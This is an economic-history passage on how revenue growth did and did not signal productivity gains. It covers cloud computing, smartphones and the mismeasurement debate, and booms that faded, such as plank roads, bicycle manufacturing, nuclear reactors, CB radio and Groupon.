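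The price cuts of 2014 briefly reduced AWS's revenue. It fell from $1.050 billion in the first quarter to $1.005 billion in the second, according to Channel Futures' *Amazon.com Breaks Out AWS Cloud Revenues for First Time in Q1 Report* (2015), and year-on-year growth dropped from 69 to 43 per cent. Judged by revenue alone, the business was losing momentum, but its service was becoming much cheaper and customers were almost certainly using more computing than before.

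Even these price falls could have had only a small direct effect on national growth. If the whole market had been worth $25 billion in 2015 and entirely American, its Domar weight (sales as a share of GDP) would have been about 0.14 per cent. If providers' productivity had grown as fast as their prices fell, by 10 to 25 per cent a year, the direct contribution would have been 0.01 to 0.04 percentage points a year. This estimate is too high, because some customers were abroad and some of the price fall came from cheaper chips, which growth accounting credits to chipmakers.

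### Renting and the national accounts

When a firm buys a server, statisticians count the purchase as investment, which is part of GDP. When it rents computing instead, they treat the payment as an intermediate input, like electricity or stationery. The payment adds to the provider's output and reduces the customer's value added by the same amount, so the two cancel out in GDP.

Suppose ten firms each buy a $10,000 server every four years and leave it idle most of the time. Together they invest an average of $25,000 a year. They then switch to a cloud provider that can do all their work on two such servers, and together pay it $12,000 a year. The provider invests only $5,000 a year, so measured investment falls by $20,000, although the firms have as much computing as before. The firms save $13,000 a year, which adds to GDP only when they or their customers spend it on something else, or when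 the people who used to build the extra servers find other work. Cloud revenue has grown from zero to $12,000 a year, while total spending on computing has fallen by about half.

Because the firms produce the same output with less equipment, growth accounting shows a smaller contribution from capital deepening and higher total factor productivity. The efficiency gain is small, and output per hour barely changes at first.

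American data fit this account. According to IDC, the value of servers sold to American firms fell by 11 per cent a year between 2004 and 2016, or by about three-quarters in total. Capital spending by the large cloud providers grew by 21 per cent a year from 2010 to 2015 and reached roughly $50 billion. Yet official figures for investment in IT equipment stayed weak, partly because each machine was used more fully.

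Byrne and colleagues suggest that statisticians were also missing equipment that cloud providers built for themselves. Google, for example, reportedly buys components and assembles its own servers and network equipment. National accounts should count such machines as investment, but the official tables for 2015 showed IT service firms buying $58.6 billion of electronic goods as materials and recorded no finished equipment made from them. If the missing equipment was worth as much as the components, as Byrne and colleagues assumed, investment in 2015 was $58 billion (0.32 per cent of GDP) higher than reported. Between 2007 and 2015, IT equipment investment would have grown about 2 percentage points a year faster, and GDP 0.03 points a year faster. A footnote in the same chapter puts the addition to GDP at $117 billion, without explaining the difference.

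They regard their estimate as conservative, because a finished personal computer sells for about four times the value of its electronic parts. The estimate could also be too high, because the $58 billion exceeds the large cloud providers' entire capital spending, including buildings. Many of the components must therefore have gone to other IT firms, and some may have gone into repairs. Even if the true figure were four times as large, GDP growth would have been about 0.12 percentage points a year faster, less than a tenth of the slowdown in American productivity growth after 2004.

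### Firms that rented their computers

Firm-level studies can find effects too small or scattered to show up in national figures. In *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth*, DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis followed 8,251 British firms using data for 2008, 2013 and 2015. About a third used some kind of cloud service in the later years. Older firms were more likely to do so than young ones, contrary to the common view that cloud computing appeals most to start-ups.

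Comparing firms that use cloud services with firms that don't would be unreliable, because growing firms may be more likely to adopt them. DeStefano and colleagues therefore used the spread of fibre broadband, whose fast uploads made cloud services practical. Between 2009 and 2014 about 30 per cent of Britain's telephone exchanges were upgraded for fibre. Speed fell with distance, from 80 megabits a second 200 metres along the cable to 17 at 2,000 metres. Engineers had chosen the sites of many exchanges long before, some in the nineteenth century, so a firm's distance from one had little to do with its prospects. Firms whose exchange had fibre were about 10 percentage points more likely to adopt cloud services, and the effect shrank by about 3 points for each kilometre of distance.

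Among firms that were at most ten years old in 2008, adopting cloud services because of fibre raised employment growth by 14.3 per cent a year and sales growth by 15.9 per cent a year. The uncertainty range for the employment estimate is about 5 to 25 per cent. Older firms did not grow significantly but closed more of their sites. Adopters invested 42 per cent less in IT equipment per employee, which suggests that they rented computing instead of buying equipment. The drop was concentrated in older firms, which had more equipment to replace.

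The growth effects on young firms are believable in direction but probably too large. The employment effect is nearly three times as large as in a simple comparison that only controls for fixed differences between firms. DeStefano and colleagues think this is because fibre mainly led firms with the most to gain to adopt cloud services. The results for older firms are harder to believe, since the same method implies that cloud services raised their sales per worker by 89 per cent, compared with 12 per cent in the simple comparison. If every older firm that adopted had gained that much, British productivity should have risen strongly between 2008 and 2015, but it hardly rose. Sales per worker also rise automatically when a firm closes its IT department and pays an outside company to do the work. Value added per worker would be a better measure because it subtracts the payment.

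DeStefano and colleagues also make a rough estimate that cloud services raised British employment by about 4 per cent between 2008 and 2015. Total employment grew by only about 6 per cent in those years, so cloud services would have accounted for about two-thirds of the growth. As they acknowledge, the estimate ignores effects on the rest of the economy, and young firms that grew must have taken many of their workers and customers from other firms.

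Jin and McElheran (2024), in *Economies Before Scale*, found a similar pattern in American factories. They used Census records on more than 26,000 manufacturing plants a year from 2006 to 2014, including many less than five years old, to compare plants that rented IT services with plants that bought their own equipment. Renting raised productivity most in a plant's first five years and also improved its chances of survival. Owned equipment also made surviving young plants more productive, but it made young plants less likely to survive. A new plant's sales are hard to predict, and rented computing is easy to cancel. In support of this explanation, they found that renting brought larger gains where uncertainty was greater, even for older plants.

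Young plants' gains from renting IT were not statistically detectable until after 2009, about when providers began offering cloud services suitable for larger businesses. Jin and McElheran could not separate cloud services from other rented IT, so this timing is their main evidence that the cloud caused the gains.

Both studies suggest that young businesses gained the most. These businesses account for a small part of national output, and about half of them fail within five years. A technology that helps them can be important for competition but take a long time to affect the national average.

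### Cheaper servers, or a base for later technologies?

On one view, cloud computing is just a cheaper way of supplying something firms already had. The declines in server sales and in older firms' IT investment support this view. It also fits Byrne and Corrado's earlier conclusion that the productivity benefits were not yet particularly evident in national data, even after they corrected equipment prices.

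On the other view, the main benefit of cloud computing is what it lets customers invent. The Technology Policy Institute's *Cloud Computing* makes this argument, and the young firms' growth gives it some support, since a firm that only saved on servers would have little reason to hire so many people. In 2014 AWS introduced Lambda, which runs customers' code without requiring them to manage servers, and Byrne and colleagues thought that cheaper software development could in time matter for the whole economy.

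The growth of AI since then is the strongest example. Anthropic trains its Claude models on an AWS cluster of more than 500,000 chips designed by Amazon. Amazon spent $131.8 billion on property and equipment in 2025, up from $83.0 billion in 2024, and says the increase was mainly for AI. It could build at that pace partly because it already had data centres, experienced staff and paying customers.

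Measuring the cloud's contribution to AI requires estimating what AI developers would have done without it, as Fogel did for railways. Large companies such as Google trained models in their own data centres. Smaller developers would have had to raise money for buildings and machines before they had a product to sell, which would probably have delayed them by some years. The cloud's contribution is the value of avoiding that delay, which is much less than the value of AI itself. No one can estimate this contribution well until AI's effect on the economy is clearer.

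The cost-saving view therefore explains the measured record up to the late 2010s, while the case for the second view depends mostly on AI. Revenue can't show which view is right, because cloud and AI revenue have become hard to separate. Amazon reported that AWS's sales grew by 28 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, up from 20 per cent in 2025. Some of those sales were to AI developers, so adding cloud revenue to AI revenue would count that money twice.

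## Smartphones and the mobile internet during the productivity slowdown

Consumers took up smartphones while businesses were moving their computing into rented data centres. Phones that could run software had been on sale since the 1990s, but the mass market dates from the iPhone, which Apple released in June 2007. Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, hoped to sell 10 million in 2008, about 1 per cent of the world mobile phone market. Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft, thought there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share.

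In the table, the iPhone figures come from Apple's accounts, the advertising figures from the Interactive Advertising Bureau and the ownership figures from Pew Research Center surveys. The shares of GDP are calculated.

| Year | iPhone sales worldwide ($ billion) | As % of world GDP | US mobile advertising ($ billion) | As % of US GDP | US adults with a smartphone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 80 | 0.11 | 3.4 | 0.02 | 46% |
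| 2015 | 155 | 0.21 | 20.7 | 0.11 | 68% |
| 2017 | 141 | 0.17 | 49.9 | 0.26 | 77% |
| 2019 | 142 | 0.16 | 86.7 | 0.40 | 81% |

Manufacturers worldwide sold about 120 million smartphones in 2007 and about 1.4 billion a year by the mid-2010s. At roughly $300 each, sales in the mid-2010s came to over $400 billion a year, or a little more than 0.5 per cent of world GDP. Cloud computing took nineteen years to reach 0.4 per cent of world GDP.

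Apple opened its app store in 2008, and customers spent more than $10 billion there in 2013. A study that Apple supported estimated the store's 2019 sales of digital goods at $61 billion and the total for the whole "ecosystem" at $519 billion. Most of that total was the price of physical goods and services, such as groceries and taxi rides, that people ordered through apps. The Texas researchers reached their large totals for the "Internet economy" in much the same way.

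Over the same years American output per hour grew slowly, by 0.8 per cent a year in 2011–18 compared with 3.1 per cent in 1996–2004. Smartphones did not end the slowdown, which they could not have caused because it began before the iPhone existed. Some economists and many people in the technology industry concluded that the gains were real but missing from the statistics.

### The missing output

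Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, worked out how much the statistics would have to be missing. Labour productivity growth in 2005–15 was 0.381 percentage points a quarter lower than in 1995–2004. Over the 43 quarters to the autumn of 2015, the difference compounds to

1.00381^43 = 1.178

so output would have been 17.8 per cent higher without the slowdown. On the whole of GDP, that comes to $3.2 trillion a year. But the productivity figures cover only about three-quarters of the economy, and if the rest did not slow at all, the loss was $2.4 trillion. A rougher series for the whole economy gave $2.7 trillion, or $8,400 for every American, and he used this figure. The published version, Syverson (2017), raised it to $3 trillion or more.

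Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, also arrived at $3 trillion, or 24 per cent of business-sector output.

Uncounted gains can explain this slowdown, like the one after 1973, only if they grew. The technologies that spread after 2004 would have to have added $8,400 of uncounted value per person, beyond any that people already enjoyed in 2004.

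### Why better prices made the slowdown larger

Byrne and colleagues accepted that the statistics contained errors and asked whether those errors had grown. They replaced official prices for computers and communications equipment with quality-adjusted prices from research studies, then made more speculative corrections for other equipment and software. Finally, they counted spending on training, reorganisation and other intangible investment that GDP leaves out. The table gives annual percentage growth in business output per hour after each step.

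| | 1995–2004 | 2004–14 | Slowdown (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures | 3.26 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Corrected prices for computers and communications equipment | 3.53 | 1.57 | 1.96 |
| Other equipment and software corrected too | 3.64 | 1.63 | 2.01 |
| Intangible investment added | 3.75 | 1.62 | 2.13 |

Together the corrections raise growth in both periods, but they raise it more in the earlier one, and each correction makes the slowdown larger. The official index understated the annual fall in computer prices by about 8 percentage points in 1995–2004 and about 12 points in 2004–14. But domestic production of computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9 per cent of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5 per cent by 2014. As a rough calculation, an 8-point error in an industry with the earlier share understates national growth by 0.23 points a year, while a 12-point error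 in one with the later share understates it by only 0.06 points.

Suppose a phone assembled in China sells for the same price as last year's model but has a better camera, an improvement worth $50 to the buyer. If statisticians miss the improvement, they understate both American consumption and imports by $50. GDP is consumption plus other spending minus imports, so the two errors cancel. American engineers design many of these phones and write much of their software, but this work raises measured American output only to the extent that businesses in the United States are paid for it.

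Byrne and colleagues also tried an assumption chosen to favour the mismeasurement view. They supposed that the official figures for software prices were right until 2004, but that prices then fell 5 percentage points a year faster than the figures showed. This added about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth after 2004. They were less sure of their corrections for recent years, because software and specialised equipment, which are hard to price, had grown to 68 per cent of IT investment. But an error confined to software would not explain why total factor productivity growth slowed in about two-thirds of industries, including retailing and manufacturing, whose output is fairly easy to measure.

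### Advertising and leisure time

American spending on mobile advertising rose about 25-fold between 2012 and 2019, but much of this money had previously been spent elsewhere. Newspapers lost about $35 billion of annual advertising between 2006 and 2018. The national accounts treat advertising as a cost to the firms that buy it, so GDP stays the same when a shop moves its budget from a newspaper to Facebook.

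Another approach counts the free content that advertising pays for as household consumption. Byrne and colleagues report that this would raise the level of GDP by about 0.5 per cent but annual growth by less than 0.01 percentage points, because advertising is a small and fairly stable share of the economy. Online advertising may also reach people more cheaply, at 11 cents per viewer-hour in 2012 compared with 54 cents for broadcast television. If an online advertisement costs half as much as a traditional one of the same quality, the shift online would add about 0.025 percentage points to annual growth.

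People mainly spend time, rather than money, to use Facebook or YouTube. Byrne and colleagues compare this to playing football with one's children. GDP includes the ball but not the game, even though people buy the ball to play the game. Likewise, GDP includes the phone and the data plan but not the hour spent looking at friends' photographs. Some free services, such as WhatsApp and Skype, even reduce GDP by replacing calls and text messages that people used to pay for.

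Erik Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh estimated from the time people spent online that the value of free digital services grew by about $25 billion a year in 2002–11. That equals roughly 0.3 percentage points of business productivity growth a year. Byrne and colleagues argue against adding this to measured productivity growth, because they are asking how much the economy produces for the market in an hour of work. That definition is reasonable, but it does not imply that the services are worth little. Adding the 0.3 points would offset only about a sixth of the slowdown, and less after allowing for similar gains in earlier years.

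Syverson reached a similar conclusion after updating the most generous method he could find. He valued every hour of leisure at the average after-tax wage of $21.90, which made the average person's income, including leisure, $128,400 a year. The method's highest estimate puts the internet's value at 3 per cent of that, or about $3,850. Broadband had spread from about 12 per cent of people in 2004 to about 80 per cent in 2015, so he calculated a total gain of $842 billion, less than a third of the missing output. The other estimates he updated, which were mostly based on what households paid for internet access, ranged from $17 billion to $132 billion.

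### Countries with more IT did not slow more

If free digital services had hidden productivity gains, the slowdown should look worst in countries that used or produced the most digital technology. Syverson tested this with data on 30 countries, mostly OECD members. Labour productivity growth slowed in all of them except Spain, and average growth fell from 2.58 per cent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.38 per cent in 2005–14.

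He then compared the size of each country's slowdown with the share of its households that had broadband in 2007, and found no relationship. Countries that differed by one standard deviation in broadband use (about 18 percentage points) differed in their slowdown by about 0.02 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way. Digital services could still have had a small effect, but one large enough to explain the average slowdown of 1.2 points would probably have been visible. The share of the economy that produces information technology did not explain the differences either, once he left out Ireland, where that share was twice the average.

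The test is weaker for smartphones. Households with broadband in 2007 were using desktop and laptop computers, and the ranking of countries may have changed once people could go online by phone. If smartphones spread at about the same speed everywhere, a similar amount of growth from them could have gone unmeasured in every country, and a comparison between countries would miss it.

Syverson's calculation for the digital industries does not have this weakness. Electronics makers, telephone and internet companies, media companies and computer service firms together added about $545 billion to real American output between 2004 and 2015. If they were the source of all $2.7 trillion in missing output, their true output in 2015 would have been nearly five times its 2004 level, instead of 64 per cent higher. If they were the source of only one-third of it, they would still have grown almost three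 times as much as the statistics show.

### What people would accept to give up free services

These calculations infer value from spending and time, but Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, asked people directly. They gave each person in a representative sample of American Facebook users a single choice between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a certain sum, which varied from $1 to $1,000. To give participants a reason to answer honestly, they carried out the choices of one person in every 200 and checked that those who took the money stayed off Facebook.

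Half of the users would have given up Facebook for $48.49 in 2016 and for $37.76 in 2017. The margins of error overlap widely ($32 to $72 in the first year and $27 to $52 in the second), so the fall may be due to chance. A separate experiment, reported in *How much is social media worth?*, also paid people to stop using Facebook and found a higher average value of more than $1,000 for a year.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then asked about whole categories of service in online surveys with 64,940 responses. This time, nobody received any money. The table gives the median amount people said they would need to be paid to give up each category for a year.

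| Category | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $14,760 | $17,530 |
| Email | $6,139 | $8,414 |
| Digital maps | $2,693 | $3,648 |
| Video | $991 | $1,173 |
| Online shopping | $634 | $842 |
| Social media | $205 | $322 |
| Music | $140 | $168 |
| Messaging | $135 | $155 |

People who paid for video services typically spent $120 to $240 a year, so the median value of these services was five to ten times what they paid.

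The largest values are hard to take literally. *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (Marginal Revolution, 2018) doubts that search engines are worth over $17,000 a year. The eight medians for 2017 add up to about $32,000, or three-quarters of the average American's disposable income in 2015. People can name such sums because they are asked how much they would accept to give up a service, which their income does not limit, rather than how much they could pay for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that many people need search and email for their jobs. GDP already includes that part of the value through what those people produce. A group of Dutch students, some of whom were held to their choices, gave much more varied answers, with a median of €536 a month for WhatsApp, €97 for Facebook and nothing for Twitter.

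Values for a single year are also a poor guide to growth, because search engines and email were already in wide use in 2004. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) converted the experimental results into growth rates. In the simplest form of their method, they add to GDP the money households would need to be as well off without a free service, then calculate growth from the total. For example, if income stays at $50,000 and people would need $500 to give up a new service, the total rises to $50,500, a gain of 1 per cent. If the service took ten years to spread, it would add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over that decade and nothing afterwards.

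On this measure, Facebook added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year from 2004 to 2017. Axios' *The global push to reinvent GDP* (2019) gives the total as 1.54 points, which is the higher rate summed over fourteen years, and quotes Charles Hulten calling the result "too large to be ignored". Improvements in smartphones added much more, about 0.63 points a year, but that estimate is much less certain because it depends on how much students in a Dutch laboratory valued their phone cameras. Some addition is plausible, though, because American statisticians did not start using hedonic methods to adjust smartphone prices for quality until January 2018.

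Together, the two effects would offset up to 40 per cent of the slowdown that Byrne and colleagues measured, but this estimate corrects only the later period. Mobile phones entered the American consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, when their price had already fallen by about 80 per cent, so the statistics also missed large gains before 2004. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot go back and value earlier products like these. Their work makes a good case that Americans' living standards rose faster than GDP in the smartphone years, but it can't show that the gap was wider than before.

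Smartphones combined very fast adoption and revenue growth with a large value to users and no visible rise in output per hour. Their revenue reflected how much people wanted them, but it was a poor sign of faster productivity growth because much of the manufacturing was abroad, much of the advertising money came from other media, and people used the phones largely in their own time. Workers use phones too, and Byrne and colleagues left open the possibility that the latest innovations would eventually raise productivity in services such as health care and education. Productivity growth improved in the 2020s, but that would be hard to trace to a device that most American adults had owned since about 2013.

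## Technologies whose early revenue grew fast and that stayed narrow or faded

Smartphones continued to sell, but other products grew as fast for a few years and then collapsed or stopped spreading. Their early sales looked much like those of technologies that lasted. Wooden roads, bicycles, nuclear reactors, citizens' band radio and Groupon's discount vouchers are examples from five different periods.

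### Plank roads

In the 1840s rain turned most American country roads to mud. A railway cost about $35,000 a mile and a crushed-stone road at least $3,500. A plank road, made of boards laid crosswise on timbers, cost about $1,900, according to *Responding to Relative Decline* (Majewski, Baer and Klein, 1993). The first in the United States opened near Syracuse, New York, in July 1846, and by 1853 New Yorkers had built more than 3,500 miles. Private shareholders provided almost all the money and expected to earn it back from tolls. There were more than a thousand plank roads nationwide, according to Access Magazine's *Private Toll Roads in America the First Time Around*.

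At $1,900 a mile, New York's roads represented about $6.7 million of capital. If they collected a fifth of that in tolls each year, a generous assumption, their annual revenue was about $1.3 million, or 0.04 per cent of American GDP.

The profitability of plank roads depended on how long the planks lasted. George Geddes, the engineer who built the first American one, had studied plank roads in Toronto and estimated eight years. He also believed that planks wore out in proportion to traffic, so higher costs would always come with higher toll revenue to cover them. *Plank Road Fever in Antebellum America* (Klein and Majewski 1994) shows how the estimate grew as others repeated it. A promoter in Indiana promised twelve years, and one in South Carolina promised fifteen to twenty.

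The planks lasted four or five years, even on roads with little traffic, and replacing them cost about 60 per cent of the original price of the road. To cover this, a company had to set aside 15 per cent of its capital a year if the planks lasted four years, compared with 7.5 per cent if they lasted eight. A road that earned 15 per cent after running costs could have paid a good dividend if its planks lasted eight years, but none if they lasted four. Few roads earned even that much, and New York law limited a company's repair fund to 10 per cent of its capital.

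Investors could not judge the cost of replacing the planks from the first three years of revenue, because the planks had not yet worn out. Better evidence had existed since 1841, when a Canadian engineer, Thomas Roy, called the success of the Toronto road "a mere delusion" and estimated from wooden wharves and canal locks that planks would last three to four years, but probably few American investors read him.

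Road building stopped in 1854, and almost 40 per cent of the mileage open in 1855 no longer existed by 1860. John Taylor, an Albany businessman, invested $900 in three roads and received less than $80 in dividends over twelve years.

Many shareholders lived along the route and hoped mainly for higher land prices and more trade, not dividends. Majewski and colleagues found that townships whose population grew more slowly invested more per head, although growth explained only about 14 per cent of the variation. Much of the money therefore came from places that badly needed the roads to succeed, so investment was a poor measure of the roads' prospects.

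### The bicycle boom

Bicycles had a stronger claim to be an important technology. The chain-driven "safety" design, the air-filled tyre and cheap weldless steel tube turned cycling from a dangerous hobby into something most adults could do. Bikecult's *Bicycles and Automobiles in Selected Countries in Millions, 1985-88* compiled the American sales figures below from trade and government sources. The early figures are round numbers and probably rough.

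| Year | Bicycles sold in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1890 | 340,000 |
| 1895 | 800,000 |
| 1897 | 2,000,000 |
| 1899 | 1,180,000 |
| 1904 | 250,000 |
| 1909 | 234,000 |
| 1947 | 2,800,000 |

Bicycle sales grew by nearly 60 per cent a year between 1895 and 1897, then fell by 87 per cent in seven years. They did not pass the 1897 level again until 1947. The newspaper report *Bicycles on the Wane* cites census figures showing that the industry employed 81 per cent fewer wage earners in 1905 than in 1900.

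In Britain the boom took place largely on the stock market. Almost 700 cycle companies floated between 1895 and 1897 (Quinn and Turner 2020, *Wheeler-Dealers*). Quinn (2016), in *Technological Revolutions and Speculative Finance*, reports that the cycle companies floated in 1896 raised over £17 million, around an eighth of all the capital issued in Britain that year. His index of cycle shares more than tripled between January and May 1896, and by the end of 1898 it had fallen 76 per cent from its peak. By 1910, 113 of the 134 companies he could trace no longer existed in their original form.

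Current income seemed to justify the share prices. In May 1896 the average cycle company's next dividend was 18 per cent of the face value of its shares, but by 1899 the average had fallen to 1.4 per cent. One tyre company paid an early dividend of 100 per cent, but the money probably came from a promoter who wanted to push up its share price, not from profits.

*The Economist* wrote in April 1896 that it was "impossible to say how long the rage for cycling will last", but production and ridership figures gave some idea. Britain was making about 750,000 bicycles a year and had about 1.5 million cyclists. If a bicycle lasts ten years, those riders needed only 150,000 replacements a year. Leaving aside exports, Britain would have needed 7.5 million cyclists, more than a fifth of the population, to sustain that output on replacements alone. Most sales in 1896 were first purchases, which would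 fall once most people who wanted a bicycle had one.

At a plausible average price of about £12, those 750,000 bicycles brought in £9 million, or roughly 0.6 per cent of British national income. American electricity suppliers had about the same share of their economy in 1910. The bicycle industry collapsed soon after reaching that share, while the productivity boom in electricity came a decade later.

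In France and most other countries, the bicycle became cheaper and turned into ordinary transport, and output kept rising after the fashion for it had passed. Its parts proved to have wider uses than the bicycle itself, and the British companies that did well in the long run mostly moved into related products, such as tyres for other vehicles (Dunlop), motorcycles (Triumph) and cars (Rover).

### Nuclear power

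Electric utilities ordered nuclear reactors in two waves. The first full-scale civilian plant in the United States had opened in 1957 at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, with government money. In December 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered a reactor at Oyster Creek from General Electric for a fixed price, and said the plant would compete with coal without a subsidy. Orders rose from 7 in 1965 to about 30 in 1967, dipped, and reached 41 in 1973. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated the industry, expected about 1,000 reactors by 2000.

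US utilities ordered only two nuclear reactors in 1978, and later cancelled every one ordered after 1973. The country had 104 operating reactors in 2000. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) counts nuclear power and British bicycle manufacturing among the building booms that ended in a bust.

The low prices of the 1960s had misled buyers. General Electric and its rival Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants at fixed prices to establish the market, and lost heavily on them. Costs kept rising after utilities began to bear them. Plants begun in 1966–67 cost about twice the original estimate, and those begun in 1974–75 nearly four times. Builders were scaling up designs before they had much experience of running smaller ones, and safety rules changed during construction. Growth in American electricity use also slowed, from about 7 per cent a year before the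 oil crisis of 1973 to less than half that afterwards. Orders had already dried up by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

Sales of American nuclear power grew strongly for nearly two decades after the industry had stopped winning customers, because utilities were finishing plants they had ordered years before. Nuclear plants supplied about 4 per cent of the country's electricity in 1973, 11 per cent in 1980 and 19 per cent in 1990. At the average retail price, which includes delivery, 1990 output was worth about $38 billion, or 0.6 per cent of GDP. When a product takes ten years to build, orders show a change in demand long before revenue does.

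### Citizens' band radio

Citizens' band (CB) radio lets people talk over a few miles on shared channels. The Federal Communications Commission opened the band in its modern form in 1958, and for fifteen years mainly small businesses and hobbyists used it. After the fuel shortage of 1973 and the introduction of a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, lorry drivers used CB to tell one another where to find fuel and where the police were waiting. A hit song, "Convoy", made the slang famous. The number of licensed users rose from under a million in 1973 to more than ten million in 1977.

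Manufacturers sold roughly ten million CB radios in 1976. At about $100 to $150 each, that was around $1 billion to $1.5 billion, or 0.05 to 0.08 per cent of US GDP. Sales slumped in 1977 and 1978, shops cut prices to clear their stock, and Hy-Gain, a large American maker, went bankrupt.

Each new user made CB radio slightly worse for the others, because only one person at a time can talk on a channel. If 20 drivers within range share a channel equally, each can talk for three minutes an hour, but if 200 share it, each gets 18 seconds. The US regulator increased the number of channels from 23 to 40 in January 1977, which helped users a little but left manufacturers with large stocks of 23-channel sets that were hard to sell. A telephone network, by contrast, becomes more useful as it grows, because each new subscriber gives the others another person to call.

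### Groupon and the size of its revenue

Groupon began in Chicago in November 2008. It emailed subscribers a daily offer, such as a $100 restaurant meal for $50, collected the money and passed part of it to the business. In 2010 *Forbes* called it the fastest-growing company ever, and Groupon turned down an offer of about $6 billion from Google.

When Groupon filed to go public in June 2011, it reported everything customers had paid, minus refunds, as revenue. The US securities regulator questioned this. Under accounting rules, a firm that supplies a product itself reports the full price (gross revenue), while an agent that arranges a sale for someone else reports only its commission (net revenue). Groupon was an agent because it sold vouchers for things other businesses supplied, such as restaurant meals. In September it restated its accounts to report net revenue.

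| Period | Revenue as first reported ($ million) | Revenue as restated ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 30.5 | 14.5 |
| 2010 | 713.4 | 312.9 |
| First quarter of 2011 | 644.7 | 295.5 |

The change cut the company's reported revenue for 2010 by 56 per cent, though its sales were the same. On a $50 voucher, it now reported about $22 instead of $50. Revenue grew about 23-fold between 2009 and 2010 on the old measure and about 22-fold on the new one. The restatement therefore made little difference to comparisons of growth rates, but a large difference to the level of revenue, which determines an industry's weight in the economy.

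Groupon went public in November 2011 at a valuation of nearly $13 billion. Its revenue rose from $1.6 billion that year to a little over $3 billion in the mid-2010s, then fell below $0.5 billion by 2024. Accounting contributed to both the rise and the fall. When Groupon started selling goods on its own account, it counted the full sale price as revenue, but around 2020 it went back to acting as an agent for other sellers and counted only its commission.

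Groupon also had trouble keeping its merchants. In 2010 the marketing researcher Utpal Dholakia surveyed 150 businesses that had run Groupon offers. About a third had lost money on them, and more than 40 per cent said they would not run another. A restaurant that sold a $100 meal for about $28 needed diners to come back and pay full price, and many did not. Groupon could replace the merchants who left as long as it was entering new cities, so its revenue kept growing.

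### Companies that sold to a sudden demand

Fast revenue growth can also come from causes outside a company. In October 2025 Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* looked for American companies whose annual revenue had grown from under $1 billion to over $10 billion within three years during the past half century. It found the vaccine maker Moderna, the gas exporter Cheniere Energy (2015–18), Uber (2014–17) and Google (2002–05). Only Google went on to reach $100 billion, and none of the others had passed $40 billion. The figures seem to be adjusted for inflation, since Google's reported revenue was $6.1 billion in 2005 and first passed $10 billion in 2006. The search relied heavily on AI chatbots, with manual spot checks, so it may have missed some companies.

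Epoch AI also searched for companies that more than doubled their revenue in a single year from a base above $10 billion. The chipmaker Nvidia did so twice. The drug company Gilead Sciences grew from $11 billion in 2013 to $25 billion in 2014, and Cheniere grew from $16 billion in 2021 to $33 billion in 2022, but neither of these two kept growing for long.

Moderna, Gilead and Cheniere stopped growing for different reasons. Moderna's revenue fell from $18.5 billion in 2021, almost all of it from its Covid-19 vaccine, to $3.2 billion in 2024, because most people no longer wanted regular boosters. Gilead's new drug cured hepatitis C, so patients who were successfully treated no longer needed it. The company's revenue peaked at about $33 billion in 2015 and fell to $22 billion by 2018, as the number of untreated patients shrank and rivals forced prices down. Cheniere's revenue followed the price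 of gas, which rose sharply when Russia invaded Ukraine. The company shipped about 640 cargoes in both 2022 and 2023, but its revenue fell by 39 per cent in 2023.

Revenue was a poor guide to what the companies would earn later, and the reason was publicly known in each case. The products were still important. A vaccine that lets an economy reopen is worth far more than its sales, and a cure is better for patients than a drug they must take for life.

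Google's customers had more reason to keep paying. A firm that advertises on a search engine pays when someone clicks, can see within weeks whether the clicks produce sales, and can change its spending every day. Businesses of almost every kind bought the same service. Google's annual revenue took ten years to grow from about $10 billion to $100 billion, an average of about 26 per cent a year. Much of that money had previously gone to newspapers and other media, so even lasting revenue need not mean that the whole economy is producing more.

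### Why growth stopped

Bicycles ran out of first-time buyers, and so did CB radio once most interested drivers had a set. Cost ended both the nuclear orders and the plank roads. Reactors became more expensive as the industry grew, while plank roads had always been too expensive, which their owners only discovered when the planks rotted. Congestion had a similar effect on CB radio, though the burden fell on users instead of manufacturers. Moderna and Cheniere depended on temporary events. This was only partly true of CB radio, because the speed limit that had made it popular remained in force for another decade after sales collapsed.

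Better substitutes, which people often blame, rarely explain the timing of these declines. Cars did not end the bicycle boom, since the United States had only about 8,000 of them in 1900, after bicycle sales had already dropped by 40 per cent. Mobile phone service began in 1983, several years after the CB radio slump. Plank roads mostly gave way to gravel and earth roads, which were worse to travel on but cheaper to maintain. Substitutes help explain why some of these technologies never recovered. Only coal was an important substitute during the boom itself, because utilities could always build a coal plant instead of a nuclear reactor.

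Accounting affected how large Groupon looked but did not cause its decline. Accounting mattered more for the plank roads, whose early profits left out most of the cost of wear on the road.

### What an observer could have seen in the third year

General-purpose technologies are put to many uses, keep improving and prompt their buyers to invent things. Repeat purchases are a fourth sign, because they show that customers still want a product after trying it. The table shows which of these signs were present in about the third year of each boom and, for comparison, three years after Edison's first American power station opened. The starting dates are judgement calls, and different dates would change some entries.

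| Technology | Variety of uses | Repeat purchases | Improvement | Inventions by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plank roads, 1849 | Short trips | Yes, tolls on every trip | Little | None of note |
| Bicycles, 1897 | Riding | Rare, since they last years | Rapid | Few outside the trade |
| Nuclear reactors, 1966 | Generating electricity | Orders from new buyers | Larger designs, untested | None |
| CB radio, 1976 | Talking to nearby drivers | Rare | More channels | Slang and clubs |
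| Groupon, 2011 | Discounts | Weak among merchants | Little | None |
| Electricity, 1885 | Almost all lighting | Yes, every month | Rapid | First motors in factories |

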